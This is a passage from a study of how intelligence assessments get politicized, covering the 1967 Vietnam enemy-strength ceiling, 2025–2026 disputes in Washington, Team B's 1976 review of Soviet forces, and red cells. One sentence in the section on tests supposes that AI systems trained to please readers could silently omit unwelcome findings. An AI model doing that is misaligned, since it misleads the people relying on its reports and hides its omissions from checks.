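Leaders can ignore assessments they dislike, but Rovner argues that some risk a scandal by trying to change them because they need intelligence to persuade other people. The public assumes that the agencies know secrets, so the agencies' support makes a controversial policy look well founded. Honest estimates do a poor job of promoting a policy because they are full of caveats.

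According to Rovner's "oversell model", leaders pressure analysts when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and face domestic opposition that could defeat it. Both conditions are necessary. President Lyndon Johnson's administration at first ignored intelligence on Vietnam, and politicized it only when the administration had to defend a large war to a doubtful public. The model also applies to the pressure he sees behind Team B, a rival team that reassessed Soviet forces in 1976.

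His evidence comes from three pairs of cases, which is too few to settle much. But under his model, a reader has most reason to suspect a convenient assessment just after a leader has made a public claim and would be embarrassed if the agencies contradicted it.

### The ceiling of 300,000

In 1967 the American military command in Vietnam (MACV) put enemy strength in South Vietnam at just under 300,000. CIA analysts thought it was nearer 500,000, and Sam Adams, the agency's most persistent researcher on the question, estimated 600,000. The CIA later published a history of the dispute, Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, which draws on the secret cables.

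Most of the gap came from irregulars, such as guerrillas and part-time village militia. MACV had long counted between 100,000 and 120,000 of them, while the CIA's estimators thought there were 250,000 to 300,000. Analysts could honestly disagree about the number. MACV argued that the evidence on part-timers was thin and that they had little military importance. Washington also had reasons to defer to Saigon. According to the CIA's *The 'Order of Battle' Problem*, the command's intelligence chief there had better access to raw reports and more analysts.

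In private, though, MACV's officers gave other reasons. General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, cabled in August that counting the self-defence forces would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, while the command had been telling reporters it was about 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success," he wrote, and he recommended leaving those forces out. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the section that did the counting, told a CIA analyst that he personally agreed with the estimate of 500,000 but "our hands are tied". In CIA's *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text*, Adams noted that MACV even had an unpublished study that found 198,000 irregulars.

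Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had grown suspicious of MACV's figures and in April 1967 asked the CIA for regular estimates of its own. This competitive analysis might have given him two numbers to compare. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, saw how disruptive it could be. He commissioned a special National Intelligence Estimate and told the agencies to agree on a figure. When they could not, he sent his assistant for Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon.

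On 10 September Carver cabled that MACV was "stonewalling, obviously under orders". He concluded that its commander, General William Westmoreland, had in effect ordered his staff to keep the total below 300,000. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme, objected that counting the irregulars would produce "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000". According to the CIA's George Allen, Komer told Carver over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point". On 14 September Carver gave in, and the two sides agreed to give no number for the irregulars.

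| Date | Source | Enemy strength in South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | National Intelligence Estimate | 285,000–305,000 |
| December 1966 | Sam Adams | 600,000 |
| May 1967 | MACV | 292,000 |
| May 1967 | CIA reply to the State Department | About 500,000, perhaps more |
| September 1967 | Saigon agreement | 249,000, plus 85,000 political cadres; no figure for irregulars |
| November 1967 | Special estimate | At most 208,000 |

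Participants disagree about whether Helms ordered the surrender. Adams remembered a cable that left no choice, while Carver said he had proposed the deal himself. Helms said in 1992 that he recalled no such order, but that Carver already knew Helms wanted agreed figures and that it "didn't mean a damn" which ones. Ford suspects Helms was saving his influence for a bigger argument about the bombing of North Vietnam.

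The numbers kept falling after the agreement. MACV announced a total of 242,000, its classified estimate gave 235,000, and the final estimate gave 208,000 at most. The body of the estimate described the enemy's whole organisation as "considerably greater", but the smaller figures appeared at the front. Anyone who compared them with the previous year's would have thought the enemy had lost nearly 100,000 people, unless they noticed that the categories had changed.

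Eight days later Westmoreland told the National Press Club that the enemy was "certainly losing". At the end of January 1968 communist forces attacked throughout South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. The attacks stunned the American public and badly damaged the government's credibility.

The low count was only part of the reason for the surprise. The CIA's Saigon station had warned in December that a major offensive was coming, but Carver had told the White House not to treat that warning as the agency's considered view. The CIA's total may also have been too high. According to War on the Rocks' *Cooking the Books on the Islamic State and the Viet Cong* (2015), the scholar James Wirtz has pointed out that the forces that fought at Tet looked too small to match that total. Some of the captured documents behind Adams's figures may have been written by local Viet Cong officials who wanted their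 superiors to think that recruitment was on target.

An estimate can be politicized and still be closer to the truth than its rival. The evidence of pressure in 1967 is that commanders fixed the total for enemy strength before anyone had finished counting its parts, and for reasons unrelated to the enemy. Most of that evidence came out years later. Hawkins and his former chief testified about the ceiling at the 1984–85 trial of Westmoreland's lawsuit against CBS over a broadcast on the subject. MACV's head of estimates, who had defended the figure in Saigon, eventually admitted to Allen that "of course" he had never believed it.

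### Washington in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Curlee, then at the National Security Council, passed on a question from Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser. Miller wanted to know whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. The wording closely matched the conditions for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. An administration is entitled to ask whether the facts meet a legal test, so the question alone was not pressure.

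The National Intelligence Council came under pressure after it found against Miller's theory, a finding that undercut the administration's case in court. Curlee reports that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, urged the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding. The acting chair refused, and in May 2025 Gabbard removed him and another senior analyst.

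Political pressure is less clear in the case of the Defense Intelligence Agency. After American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency initially assessed that the damage would delay the programme by only months, while President Trump said the strikes had obliterated it. The agency's director lost his job in August. Curlee attributes the dismissal to the damage assessments, which is plausible given the order of events. But in the Venezuelan case she also describes an attempt to change the finding, which is stronger evidence of political pressure than a dismissal alone.

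The administration says it is removing existing political bias. *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (Myre, 2026) reports that it has justified its wider overhaul of the agencies by citing a "deep state". Its best evidence is a CIA review, released in July 2025, of the 2016 assessment that Russia had interfered in the US election to help Trump. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said that agency heads had created "a politically charged environment that triggered an atypical analytic process" (Wiggins, 2025). Even Curlee, a severe critic of the administration, accepts that the review found real faults. The analysts had too little time, managers restricted access to the evidence too tightly, and the assessment included the Steele dossier, a collection of unproven claims about Trump, despite senior analysts' objections.

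Complaints of bias before Trump extend beyond that one assessment. John Gentry, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, told RAND researchers that superiors in the Obama years had warned analysts to avoid terms that might invite criticism of policy, and that agencies left out subjects "because the results might displease superiors" (The Intercept, 2024). He also told the Washington Free Beacon that anti-Trump conversations were common in the CIA's analytical units.

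Critics reply that the remedy is worse than the problem. The 2016 assessment's principal author, now retired, told reporters that nobody had interfered with its findings on Russia and called the review "100 percent a political move". A bipartisan Senate committee that included Marco Rubio had also endorsed the assessment. Ratcliffe later ordered the CIA to retract or revise 19 other reports after an outside advisory board flagged them. The agency said this would restore objectivity, but former officials who read the three reports it released questioned its reasons, according to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*.

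The administration's evidence is a good reason to review old assessments, but it does not explain why the council's acting chair had to be removed for standing by a current one. Curlee considers such retaliation a separate form of politicization because it affects analysts who never worked on the disputed report. Intelligence officers cannot work without a security clearance, and the administration also revoked the clearances of 51 former officers on its first day and 37 more people in August 2025.

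She also describes a way to bypass the analysts. In July 2026 the White House released raw reports to support the president's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election, although the agencies had jointly concluded that China had not tried to change the result. One CIA note in the release had no date, serial number, authoring office or description of sources, all of which a reader can check for without a clearance.

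The CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity surveys staff every year. In July 2026 Shane Harris reported in *The Atlantic* that the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis had risen "significantly" since Trump's return (quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence*, 2026). The CIA has not published the results. Harris relied on people familiar with them, and it is unclear how many employees answered. Ratcliffe will probably face questions about politicization from the incoming Democratic majority in Congress, according to Intelligence Online's *La CIA de John Ratcliffe à l'épreuve du tsunami démocrate des midterms* (2026).

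### Tests, and what gets past them

An ombudsman can investigate only what somebody reports. The ombudsman for all the agencies works inside ODNI and answers to leaders who may be the subject of a complaint, so Curlee wants Congress to give the ombudsman a direct line to its oversight committees and protection against dismissal. Complaints also tend to come late. Adams took his to the CIA's inspector general in May 1968, four months after Tet began.

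Staff surveys reach people who would never complain formally. In a 2022 survey by ODNI, 18% of respondents across the intelligence agencies said they had experienced distortion or suppression of analysis in the past year. About a third of those had not sought help, and 37% of all respondents did not know what their agency's ombudsman did. But the question about distortion or suppression covered any breach of the analytic standards, including ordinary disagreements with editors. Among people dissatisfied with how the President's Daily Brief upheld the standards, 24% blamed pressure to reach consensus and 15% blamed distortion or suppression with the reader in mind. Only the second complaint sounds much like politicization. The results also leave out anyone who had resigned before the survey.

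Comparing drafts gives stronger evidence of political pressure. If an editor removes a caveat from one draft to the next, an inspector can ask why. This requires the earlier version, which may not survive if someone deletes text from the original, as a general in Baghdad did. Many edits are also improvements, so a single change is weak evidence of pressure.

The direction of many edits is more informative than the direction of one. If an honest editor is as likely to make a text less welcome to the president as more welcome, the chance that at least nine out of ten independent changes would make it more welcome is about 1%. But real edits are rarely independent, and new evidence may rightly push them all the same way. It would be fairer to compare the editor's changes on Northland with the same editor's changes on countries that the president doesn't care about.

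None of these methods catches an analyst who leaves out an unwelcome finding before writing the first draft. There is no edit to find and nobody to complain about, and the analyst can truthfully say in a survey that no one suppressed anything. Dismissals encourage this self-censorship even if no one tells the remaining analysts what to write. AI systems that have learned to tell readers what they want to hear could also omit unwelcome findings without leaving evidence of suppression.

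A reader can still look for subjects that have disappeared from the briefings. If the briefings mentioned Northland's ammunition every month but stopped after the president signed the treaty, the reader can ask whether the agency lost a satellite or an analyst became cautious.

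## Commissioning a rival team: Team B and its successors

A leader who thinks analysts have been misreading an adversary for years can commission a rival team, a temporary group that gets the same evidence as the regular analysts and writes its own assessment. The best-documented case is from 1976, when the CIA's director let outsiders reassess the Soviet Union's nuclear forces. The outsiders, usually called Team B, were split into three teams. Two studied technical questions, and the third studied Soviet objectives. Most of the argument since then has been about the third team.

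### Why the president's advisers wanted a second opinion

The idea came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of private citizens who reviewed the intelligence agencies' work. Its members included the physicist Edward Teller and George Shultz, a future secretary of state. Its chairman, the retired admiral George W. Anderson Jr., wrote to President Ford on 8 August 1975. In *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)*, Anderson (1975) told Ford that National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) "should be among the most important documents" in the field. The board thought the NIEs had been underestimating Soviet weapons and asked Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis".

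Ford met the board in the Cabinet Room that afternoon, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975). He doubted that the agencies could produce a real competitor to their own estimate. Henry Kissinger objected that outsiders lacked the knowledge to make the judgements. Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, replied that some outsiders had had access to the secrets for years.

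The board had good reason to worry. According to Garthoff's chapter on the CIA's record, *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the agencies estimated in 1964 that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Even Air Force intelligence, usually the most pessimistic agency, had expected no more than 900. The agencies had also overestimated in the past. In December 1957 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, but it had four.

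Some board members also had a political motive. Garthoff describes several as hard-liners and notes that some were helping to organise the Committee on the Present Danger, which opposed détente and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with Moscow.

In November 1975 William Colby, then director of central intelligence, put off the board's proposals in a letter released as the CIA's *Possible Revisions in the NIE Process* (1975). With the unanimous support of the agencies' heads, he suggested that the board first examine the estimate the agencies were already writing and then decide what it wanted. The board found weaknesses in the estimate and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, agreed. This sequence comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*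 (1978), the main inquiry into the experiment.

### The rules and the people

Bush and the board had settled the ground rules by June. One B team would study the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another would study defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third would study Soviet strategic objectives. All three would use the data behind that year's estimate, NIE 11-3/8-76, and write alternatives to parts of it. They would draft separately from the estimate's authors and then meet them to debate. Bush's staff would supervise, and the board's members would help choose the teams.

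"Team A" was the usual group of analysts from across the agencies. They had started work before the B teams existed, and their estimate was much broader. They also disagreed among themselves. The Defense Department had more people in the group than either the CIA or the State Department.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team on objectives. Its members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency; Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official; and Paul Wolfowitz, then at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The introduction to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the organisers chose analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

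The team's task was to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates allowed. Nobody asked a fourth team whether a good case could be made that they were less ambitious. It is easy to answer yes to a question like this. A president who asked whether a good case could be made that Northland was about to attack would also be told yes, because the field hospital and the cancelled leave are enough to support one.

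### Twelve weeks of work

The team on objectives first met on 18 August. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records Pipes's remark that the board had given them no fixed mandate, "and perhaps that's just as well". The members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the estimate made unwarranted assumptions, for instance that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. The team's library of secret documents would not be complete until the following Monday.

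In the team's defense, people such as Graham already knew the earlier estimates from their government jobs. A week later Pipes described the first task more carefully, saying the team would see whether the data allowed a different estimate of the threat and, if so, make the strongest case it could for that estimate. Still, the members had agreed on much of their criticism before they had done much of the reading.

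The team's members had generous access. They could request further documents and speak to officials, and they heard briefings from the retired estimator Sherman Kent and from George Keegan, the Air Force's intelligence chief, whose service wrote the most alarmed dissents. But most members could spare only a few days a week, and the team had at most twelve weeks. It admitted in its report that this "clearly was insufficient" and that the work had flaws.

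On 9 September it compared notes with the two technical teams. Roland Herbst explained that a missile's accuracy depends on its guidance system, and that nobody had data on the guidance systems of the two newest large missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. His group nevertheless believed that Soviet instruments were better than the estimate assumed. The air defence specialists had more data than they could evaluate in the time available.

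### What Team B argued

The team mainly accused the analysts of mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. Most American officials regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they saw nuclear weapons as a means of deterring an attack. If Soviet leaders thought the same way, they would stop building missiles once they had enough for deterrence. The analysts had expected them to stop in the 1960s, but the Soviet Union had kept building.

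Team B thought the analysts relied too heavily on "hard" data such as satellite photographs and intercepted signals, which show a country's capabilities but not its intentions. It gave more weight to "soft" data, such as Soviet military writings and speeches to party members. It concluded from these that Soviet leaders sought superiority and were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war if one came. It warned of a threat that might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

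The intelligence community's own staff compared Team B's criticisms with the estimates written since 1960 and largely accepted the charge of mirror-imaging. Their draft review, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), "sustained" the charge and attributed the mirror-imaging to too little study of Soviet doctrine. But the reviewers found that the team had "asserted, not documented" its own account of Soviet aims. They also rejected the suggestion that analysts had played down the Soviet build-up to help arms control, since the low estimates of the 1960s had ordinary analytical causes.

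A senior intelligence official replied four days later in a memo also titled *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977). He agreed that the documentation was thin, but said he would have signed Team B's report himself and had written most of the Air Force dissents that the report praised. The dispute was therefore never simply between outsiders and the agencies.

Team B's reasoning was weakest on submarine detection, where the team had the least evidence. The Soviet Union was spending heavily on ways to detect American missile submarines without relying on sound, but nobody had seen a working system. Team B found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed such a system. Analysts later treated missing evidence of Iraqi weapons in much the same way. Team B was right, though, to make the more modest complaint that the estimate gave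 too little chance of the research succeeding within ten years.

### The confrontations and the leaks

When the drafts were ready, the two sides met formally three times. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found the technical discussions the most rewarding, because each side listened and the B teams contributed constructively. The discussion of Soviet objectives was more heated and settled less.

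The difference probably lay in the questions. Both sides knew what evidence would show how accurate the SS-18 was, even if they did not have it yet, but there was no equivalent test of what Soviet leaders ultimately wanted. A frightened government and an ambitious one might both build a thousand missiles, so each side could interpret the same photographs to fit its own view.

The agencies also chose their debaters poorly, sending fairly junior specialists to face famous and articulate opponents. Pipes recalled that Team A came out of the meeting "badly mauled", in a passage quoted by the conservative blog Power Line. He was probably right, but the result is weak evidence about whether the Soviet Union wanted to win a nuclear war, because a Harvard professor and several generals should beat junior analysts in an argument either way.

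On 2 December the members discussed how to reach a wider audience, after a CIA official had refused to declassify their report. Pipes suggested publishing articles that left out the secret material, and raised the idea of using the Freedom of Information Act. Wolfowitz feared that someone would leak distorted extracts to discredit the team. On 26 December the story appeared in *The New York Times*, including a claim that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees". The Senate committee found that claim false and never learned who was responsible for the leaks. Bush and the board's chairman had told people not to talk to the press.

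The leak made one side's conclusions public while the evidence was still secret, so the agencies could not show readers why they disagreed.

### What the senators concluded

The Senate committee thought it legitimate to have outsiders review the estimates and wanted the reviews to continue. It found that all three B teams had made some useful criticisms. It objected mainly that the team on objectives represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", so that its membership had determined the outcome in advance. That team had also agreed to write alternatives to the new estimate but spent much of its effort attacking old ones, and its supervisors had allowed it to do so.

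The committee also criticised the official 1976 estimate, whose discussion of Soviet objectives it found too brief to be useful, and it thought both documents paid too much attention to military hardware. For future reviews it recommended panels with a broad range of views and closer supervision. It did not try to decide who was right about the Soviet Union.

Three senators added their own views, and they disagreed about what the experiment had been for.

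Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, called the Team B exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed to the board's letters, in which its members called the existing estimates deficient because they disagreed with the conclusions. He thought the exercise was unnecessary, because the armed services already helped write the estimates and could record dissents. He also thought it had intimidated people with more balanced opinions. Hart's evidence about motive is good, but people with a political motive can still find real errors, as the reviewers' finding on mirror-imaging shows.

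Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, thought the complaint about one-sided membership missed the point. He argued that the way to learn why estimates had been too low was to ask people who had always thought them too low. A similar team in 1962 might have consisted of people who had doubted the "missile gap", the false belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in ICBMs. Because critics will always look biased to those they criticise, Moynihan proposed judging each side by how well it "has predicted and explained recent events", and he thought the estimates of the previous dozen years had mostly failed that test.

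Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, attacked the committee's decision not to say who was right. He thought it "logically impossible" to compare the quality of two estimates while ignoring what they were about, because quality depends above all on accuracy. He suspected that the committee had implied a verdict anyway by describing the agencies as varied and Team B as narrow. Wallop wanted separate teams that would each make the best possible case, because committees that seek consensus tend to hedge until no outcome can prove them wrong.

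Wallop was right that a review of procedure cannot settle a question of fact. But people who have to decide before the facts are known can judge only the procedure. In 1978 the committee could not have known how many bombers the Soviet Union would have in 1984, but it could tell that nobody on the team had been likely to disagree with Pipes.

### The defence of Team B

Pipes continued to defend both the exercise and its conclusions. In October 1986 he published "Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth" in *Commentary* (Pipes, in *Team B*). That year he also repeated the central claim in a television interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, saying that the Soviet Union sought "global hegemony" through a grand strategy that combined military, political and economic means (*Interview with Richard Pipes*, 1986).

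Others still agree with him. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reprinted extracts from Team B's report with an introduction crediting it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. The extracts include the team's assurance that it "made every endeavor to look objectively" at the evidence, but omit the two facts most useful for judging that assurance. An ellipsis replaces the preceding sentence, which explains that the organisers chose people with a more somber view. The passage in which the team admits that it had too little time is also missing.

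### Who was right?

By the late 1990s the government had declassified much of the record, and Garthoff could compare the forecasts with what happened. He concluded that "virtually all" of Team B's criticisms of the estimate had proved wrong, always by exaggerating the danger. Garthoff was not neutral, since he had worked on estimates at the CIA and served on the American delegation to SALT, which Team B regarded with suspicion. But his figures on the official forecasts, which reflect poorly on the agencies, draw on a critical internal CIA review from 1989.

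| Subject | Official estimates | Team B in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ICBMs | In 1964: 400–700 by mid-1970 | Past estimates were far too low | 1,371 in mid-1970 |
| Military spending | For 1970: about half the true budget | Estimates were too low, and the economy imposed no limit | Estimates had been too low, but growth slowed to about 2% a year from 1976 |
| Missile accuracy | Underestimated in the early 1970s, overestimated from 1977 to 1980 | Better than the estimates assumed | Worse than Team B thought |
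| Backfire bomber | Mainly for targets in Europe and Asia | Could reach the United States; perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 by 1984, used for Europe and Asia |
| Mobile missiles | Few SS-16s, which could reach the United States | SS-16 work would continue, and shorter-range SS-20s could become ICBMs | No SS-16s deployed and no SS-20s converted |
| Finding submarines | Little chance of success in ten years | Some chance, and perhaps a system already in use | The threat did not appear |
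| Civil defence | Could not prevent massive casualties | Could in time keep casualties "to an acceptable level" | CIA studies by 1980: 15 million immediate deaths even with full evacuation and shelter |

Team B did best on the first two rows, which are mostly about the past. The team knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1970, and the agencies had corrected their own spending figures shortly before the team reported. Its forecasts were much less accurate. Garthoff sometimes makes them sound firmer than they were. For example, he leaves out the "perhaps" before the 500 Backfires, but even with that qualification the forecast was far off, at more than twice the true number.

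The case of missile accuracy shows why a rival team should not be judged by how well its discussions went. The Senate committee had found the exchange on this and other technical subjects constructive, but the outsiders overestimated Soviet accuracy. The agencies then made the same mistake in their official estimates because missile tests in 1977 and 1978 seemed to go better than expected. They did not discover the error until 1983, after years of public alarm that a surprise attack could destroy American ICBMs.

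Soviet intentions are harder to judge. The 1977 review found that Soviet planners had considered an American-style doctrine of deterrence under Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s, which supports Team B. Garthoff says there was demonstrably evidence that Soviet leaders accepted that doctrine. Part of this disagreement disappears if we separate planning to fight a nuclear war from expecting to win one. The 1976 estimate itself accepted that the Soviet Union sought the ability to fight and survive such a war. But Garthoff has found no evidence that its leaders ever believed they could win, though he concedes that nobody can fully settle the question.

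Team B's most important forecast, which it put in italics, was that within ten years Soviet leaders might well expect to have enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. Ten years later, Mikhail Gorbachev was offering concessions to end the arms race. Garthoff thinks the government had needed an imaginative "Team C", which might have considered whether the Soviet Union would weaken.

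Team B therefore failed Moynihan's test of prediction, as had the estimates it attacked. At the meeting of 9 September, one participant observed that the agencies' errors ran in cycles, with underestimation following overestimation. The agencies had overestimated Soviet missiles in the late 1950s and underestimated them in the 1960s. The CIA's 1989 review found that every year from 1974 to 1986 they overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Team B's members were right about the last error but did not foresee the next one, and they pushed the estimates upwards when these were already becoming too high.

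The experiment's direct effect on the estimates was small. Garthoff found that it made some of the CIA's statements about Soviet aims more cautious and encouraged the military agencies in their dissents, while later changes to the weapons forecasts came from new evidence. The experiment may have mattered more outside the agencies. *Team B*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* subtitled "The trillion dollar experiment", explored whether the outsiders had contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s. Pipes joined President Reagan's National Security Council staff, but Reagan had many reasons to spend more on defence, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of one report.

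### The Pentagon's assessment of Iraq and al-Qaeda

In 2002 Wolfowitz, by then deputy secretary of defense, asked the Pentagon's policy office, under Douglas Feith, to look again at the intelligence on Iraq's links to al-Qaeda. The office's staff went through the agencies' reports and prepared a briefing that described a "mature, symbiotic relationship". Its list of known contacts included an alleged meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers. The agencies had been unable to verify that meeting, and they thought the overall evidence of cooperation was much weaker than the staff had presented it.

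The staff gave the briefing to Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, in August 2002, then to George Tenet at the CIA, and in September to senior White House officials. On one slide, the staff criticised the agencies' methods, saying among other things that the agencies underestimated how hard Iraq and al-Qaeda would try to hide their relationship. The staff showed that slide to the White House but removed it for Tenet, the person best able to answer the criticism.

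In February 2007 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the office had done nothing illegal or unauthorised, since Wolfowitz had ordered the work. But he called the work "inappropriate" because the office had produced what amounted to intelligence assessments without clearly showing senior officials where they departed from the agencies' consensus. Feith objected that his staff had only been criticising intelligence, which policymakers are entitled to do. That fairly describes the slide on methods, but the office also told the White House what the relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda was, which went beyond criticism. The 9/11 Commission had by then found no evidence of a "collaborative operational relationship" between the two.

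Team B had better safeguards than the Pentagon's version of competitive analysis. Its report carried a notice that the views were its members' own and not those of the intelligence community, its members had to face the analysts they were criticising, and readers could compare its text with the official estimate. The Pentagon's version provided a second opinion without that comparison. The leaders of the office that produced it also favoured confronting Iraq, whereas Pipes and most of his colleagues at least did not answer to a department.

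### Designing a rival team

Six choices most affect whether a rival team will be worth having. The person who commissions the team can check each one without knowing whether the team or the original analysts are right.

| Choice | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The question asks only whether things are worse, or only whether they are better, than the analysts think |
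| Who picks the members | People who already dislike the official assessment choose its critics |
| Breadth of views | You can guess the report's conclusion from the list of members |
| Match in seniority | Famous people on one side face junior specialists on the other |
| Secrecy | The press gets one side's conclusions, or the analysts never see the criticism of their work |
| Standard of success | The team's supporters count it a success if the official assessment moves their way |

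Breadth is the hardest to get right. The Senate committee wanted a balanced panel, but Moynihan reasonably objected that such a panel may reproduce the compromise it is supposed to test. One solution is to commission two teams with opposing views. For Northland, one team would argue that an attack is coming and the other that this is the usual autumn exercise, and the president would see how much of the evidence each had to explain away. This costs more, and a busy reader may assume that the truth lies halfway between the two briefs. For the Backfire bomber it did not, because the true number was well below the figure that worried Team B and its role was the one the CIA had described.

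If team members expect their work to be published, they may write for a newspaper audience, but if everything stays secret, a leak can help one side while the other cannot legally respond. It helps to agree beforehand that the government will release both assessments or neither. The analysts should receive the full criticism before the leader does, with time to reply in writing, which also reduces the advantage of whoever is quicker in a debate.

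When people commission a rival team, the choice they most often leave until afterwards is how to judge its success. Team B made a good suggestion that every major estimate should carry an appendix on how the estimates of the previous two to ten years had turned out, written by people who had not drafted them. It did not propose the same for rival teams, although it wanted a new one perhaps every second year. Both sides should have to write down dated forecasts that could prove them wrong, such as the number of Backfire bombers by 1984, so that somebody can score them later. If a rival team will not name anything that would count against its view, the leader can take that into account when reading its report.

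## Keeping a permanent dissenting unit: red cells and devil's advocates

Team B's members returned to their other jobs after about twelve weeks, but an agency can also keep a permanent unit to challenge its analysts. A red cell questions prevailing views or proposes neglected possibilities, while a devil's advocate must argue against the prevailing view whatever its members believe. Many units do some of both.

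| | Temporary rival team | Permanent unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Reassess one question, then disband | Keep challenging the agency's views |
| Staff | Often outsiders, who can go home afterwards | Mostly the agency's own people, who will need another job there |
| Access | The evidence on one question | Reports on many subjects, and sometimes a direct line to senior readers |
| Topics | The person who commissions the team decides | The unit can choose many of its own |

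The last row is the main argument for permanence. In 2007 Israeli officials told the United States about a building in Syria that they thought was a nuclear reactor. Micah Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* quotes Michael Hayden, the CIA's director at the time, as saying that he gave the data to a temporary red team and told it to build a case that the building was not a reactor. Hayden already knew which question needed a second look. A permanent unit can raise a question that the director has not thought of, so it can help a leader who depends on others to set the agenda.

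### The plan that Washington shelved

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, surprising both Israeli and American intelligence. Egyptian forces had been on exercise since late September, much like Northland's brigades. In its bulletin for the day of the attack, the CIA judged that neither side seemed "bent on initiating hostilities" and that a Syrian military adventure "would be suicidal". *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) reports that three weeks after the attack William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wrote to Henry Kissinger that the agencies must somehow build "an automatic challenge" to the consensus into their work. Colby's staff predicted that everyone would want such a mechanism but would then argue about the details.

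Intelligence officials argued for more than a year about using devil's advocates. In January 1974 Daniel Graham, later a member of Team B, had one of his staff play the role at a meeting of China analysts. He also suggested adding a dissent, labelled as artificial, to estimates that had passed unanimously year after year. But most of the managers and senior officers whom Colby's staff interviewed for a study that November opposed a permanent arrangement. Some said that a devil's advocate drifts towards extreme positions because everyone knows it is an act. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to accept.

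George Carver, who had conceded the Viet Cong numbers in Saigon in 1967, replied with a memo called "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it is rash to assume they always are. Richard Shryock, who had led the review of the 1973 failure, wanted a challenger who would prod analysts before they finished a paper. He thought this person didn't need to know more than the analysts, but should lack their preconceptions and not read "every scrap of current intelligence".

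According to the study, managers were most willing to accept the versions that were least likely to have any effect. In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, proposed a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important or clearly controversial, or where an error would have very serious consequences. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it. A Senior Review Panel took on some devil's advocacy from 1977, but in 1982 it was still recommending a trial on one or two subjects.

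### The CIA's Red Cell

On the evening of 12 September 2001 George Tenet, by then the director, ordered the creation of a group of contrarians. "Tell me things others don't," he said, and make senior officials "feel uncomfortable", according to an account reproduced on the blog Isegoria. The next morning Jami Miscik, a senior manager of analysis, set up the Red Cell with two senior analysts. Marchio quotes its charge to write papers "intended to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment." Under that charge the unit doesn't have to be right, as regular analysts always do, but busy readers can also feel free to ignore what it writes.

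In an article on the early years of intelligence integration, Clement writes that most of the Red Cell's members came from the CIA's analytic directorate and that some analysts from other agencies later served tours in the unit. In WORLD's *Red Cell insider*, a former member recalled that Tenet asked for the building's "loose cannons" and "wild thinkers". The member stayed for three years and found the work liberating. The unit looked only at terrorism for about the first year, and then Tenet told it to cover everything the agency covered.

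That first year ended at about the time the agencies wrote their estimate of Iraq's weapons, which no red team or devil's advocate had challenged. If the former member's dates are right, the CIA's appointed contrarians had been working on terrorism. That was a reasonable priority in 2001, but a unit created to question everything can still miss its agency's largest error if someone else chooses what it studies.

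The Red Cell mostly writes short memos, and the government has released very little of its work. Tenet listed some early titles in his memoir, including "The View from Usama's Cave". WikiLeaks published two later memos in 2010. In one, the writers considered what would happen if French and German voters stopped being apathetic about the war in Afghanistan, and suggested that Afghan women could help make the case for the war in Europe. In the other, they asked what would follow if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

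The second memo addresses a question that regular analysts might never ask, because they study other countries. But the Red Cell does not dispute a particular CIA judgement in either memo, and advice on winning over European voters is closer to public relations than to analysis. Two leaked papers are a poor sample of more than two decades of work, so we cannot infer from them how often the Red Cell has told colleagues they were wrong.

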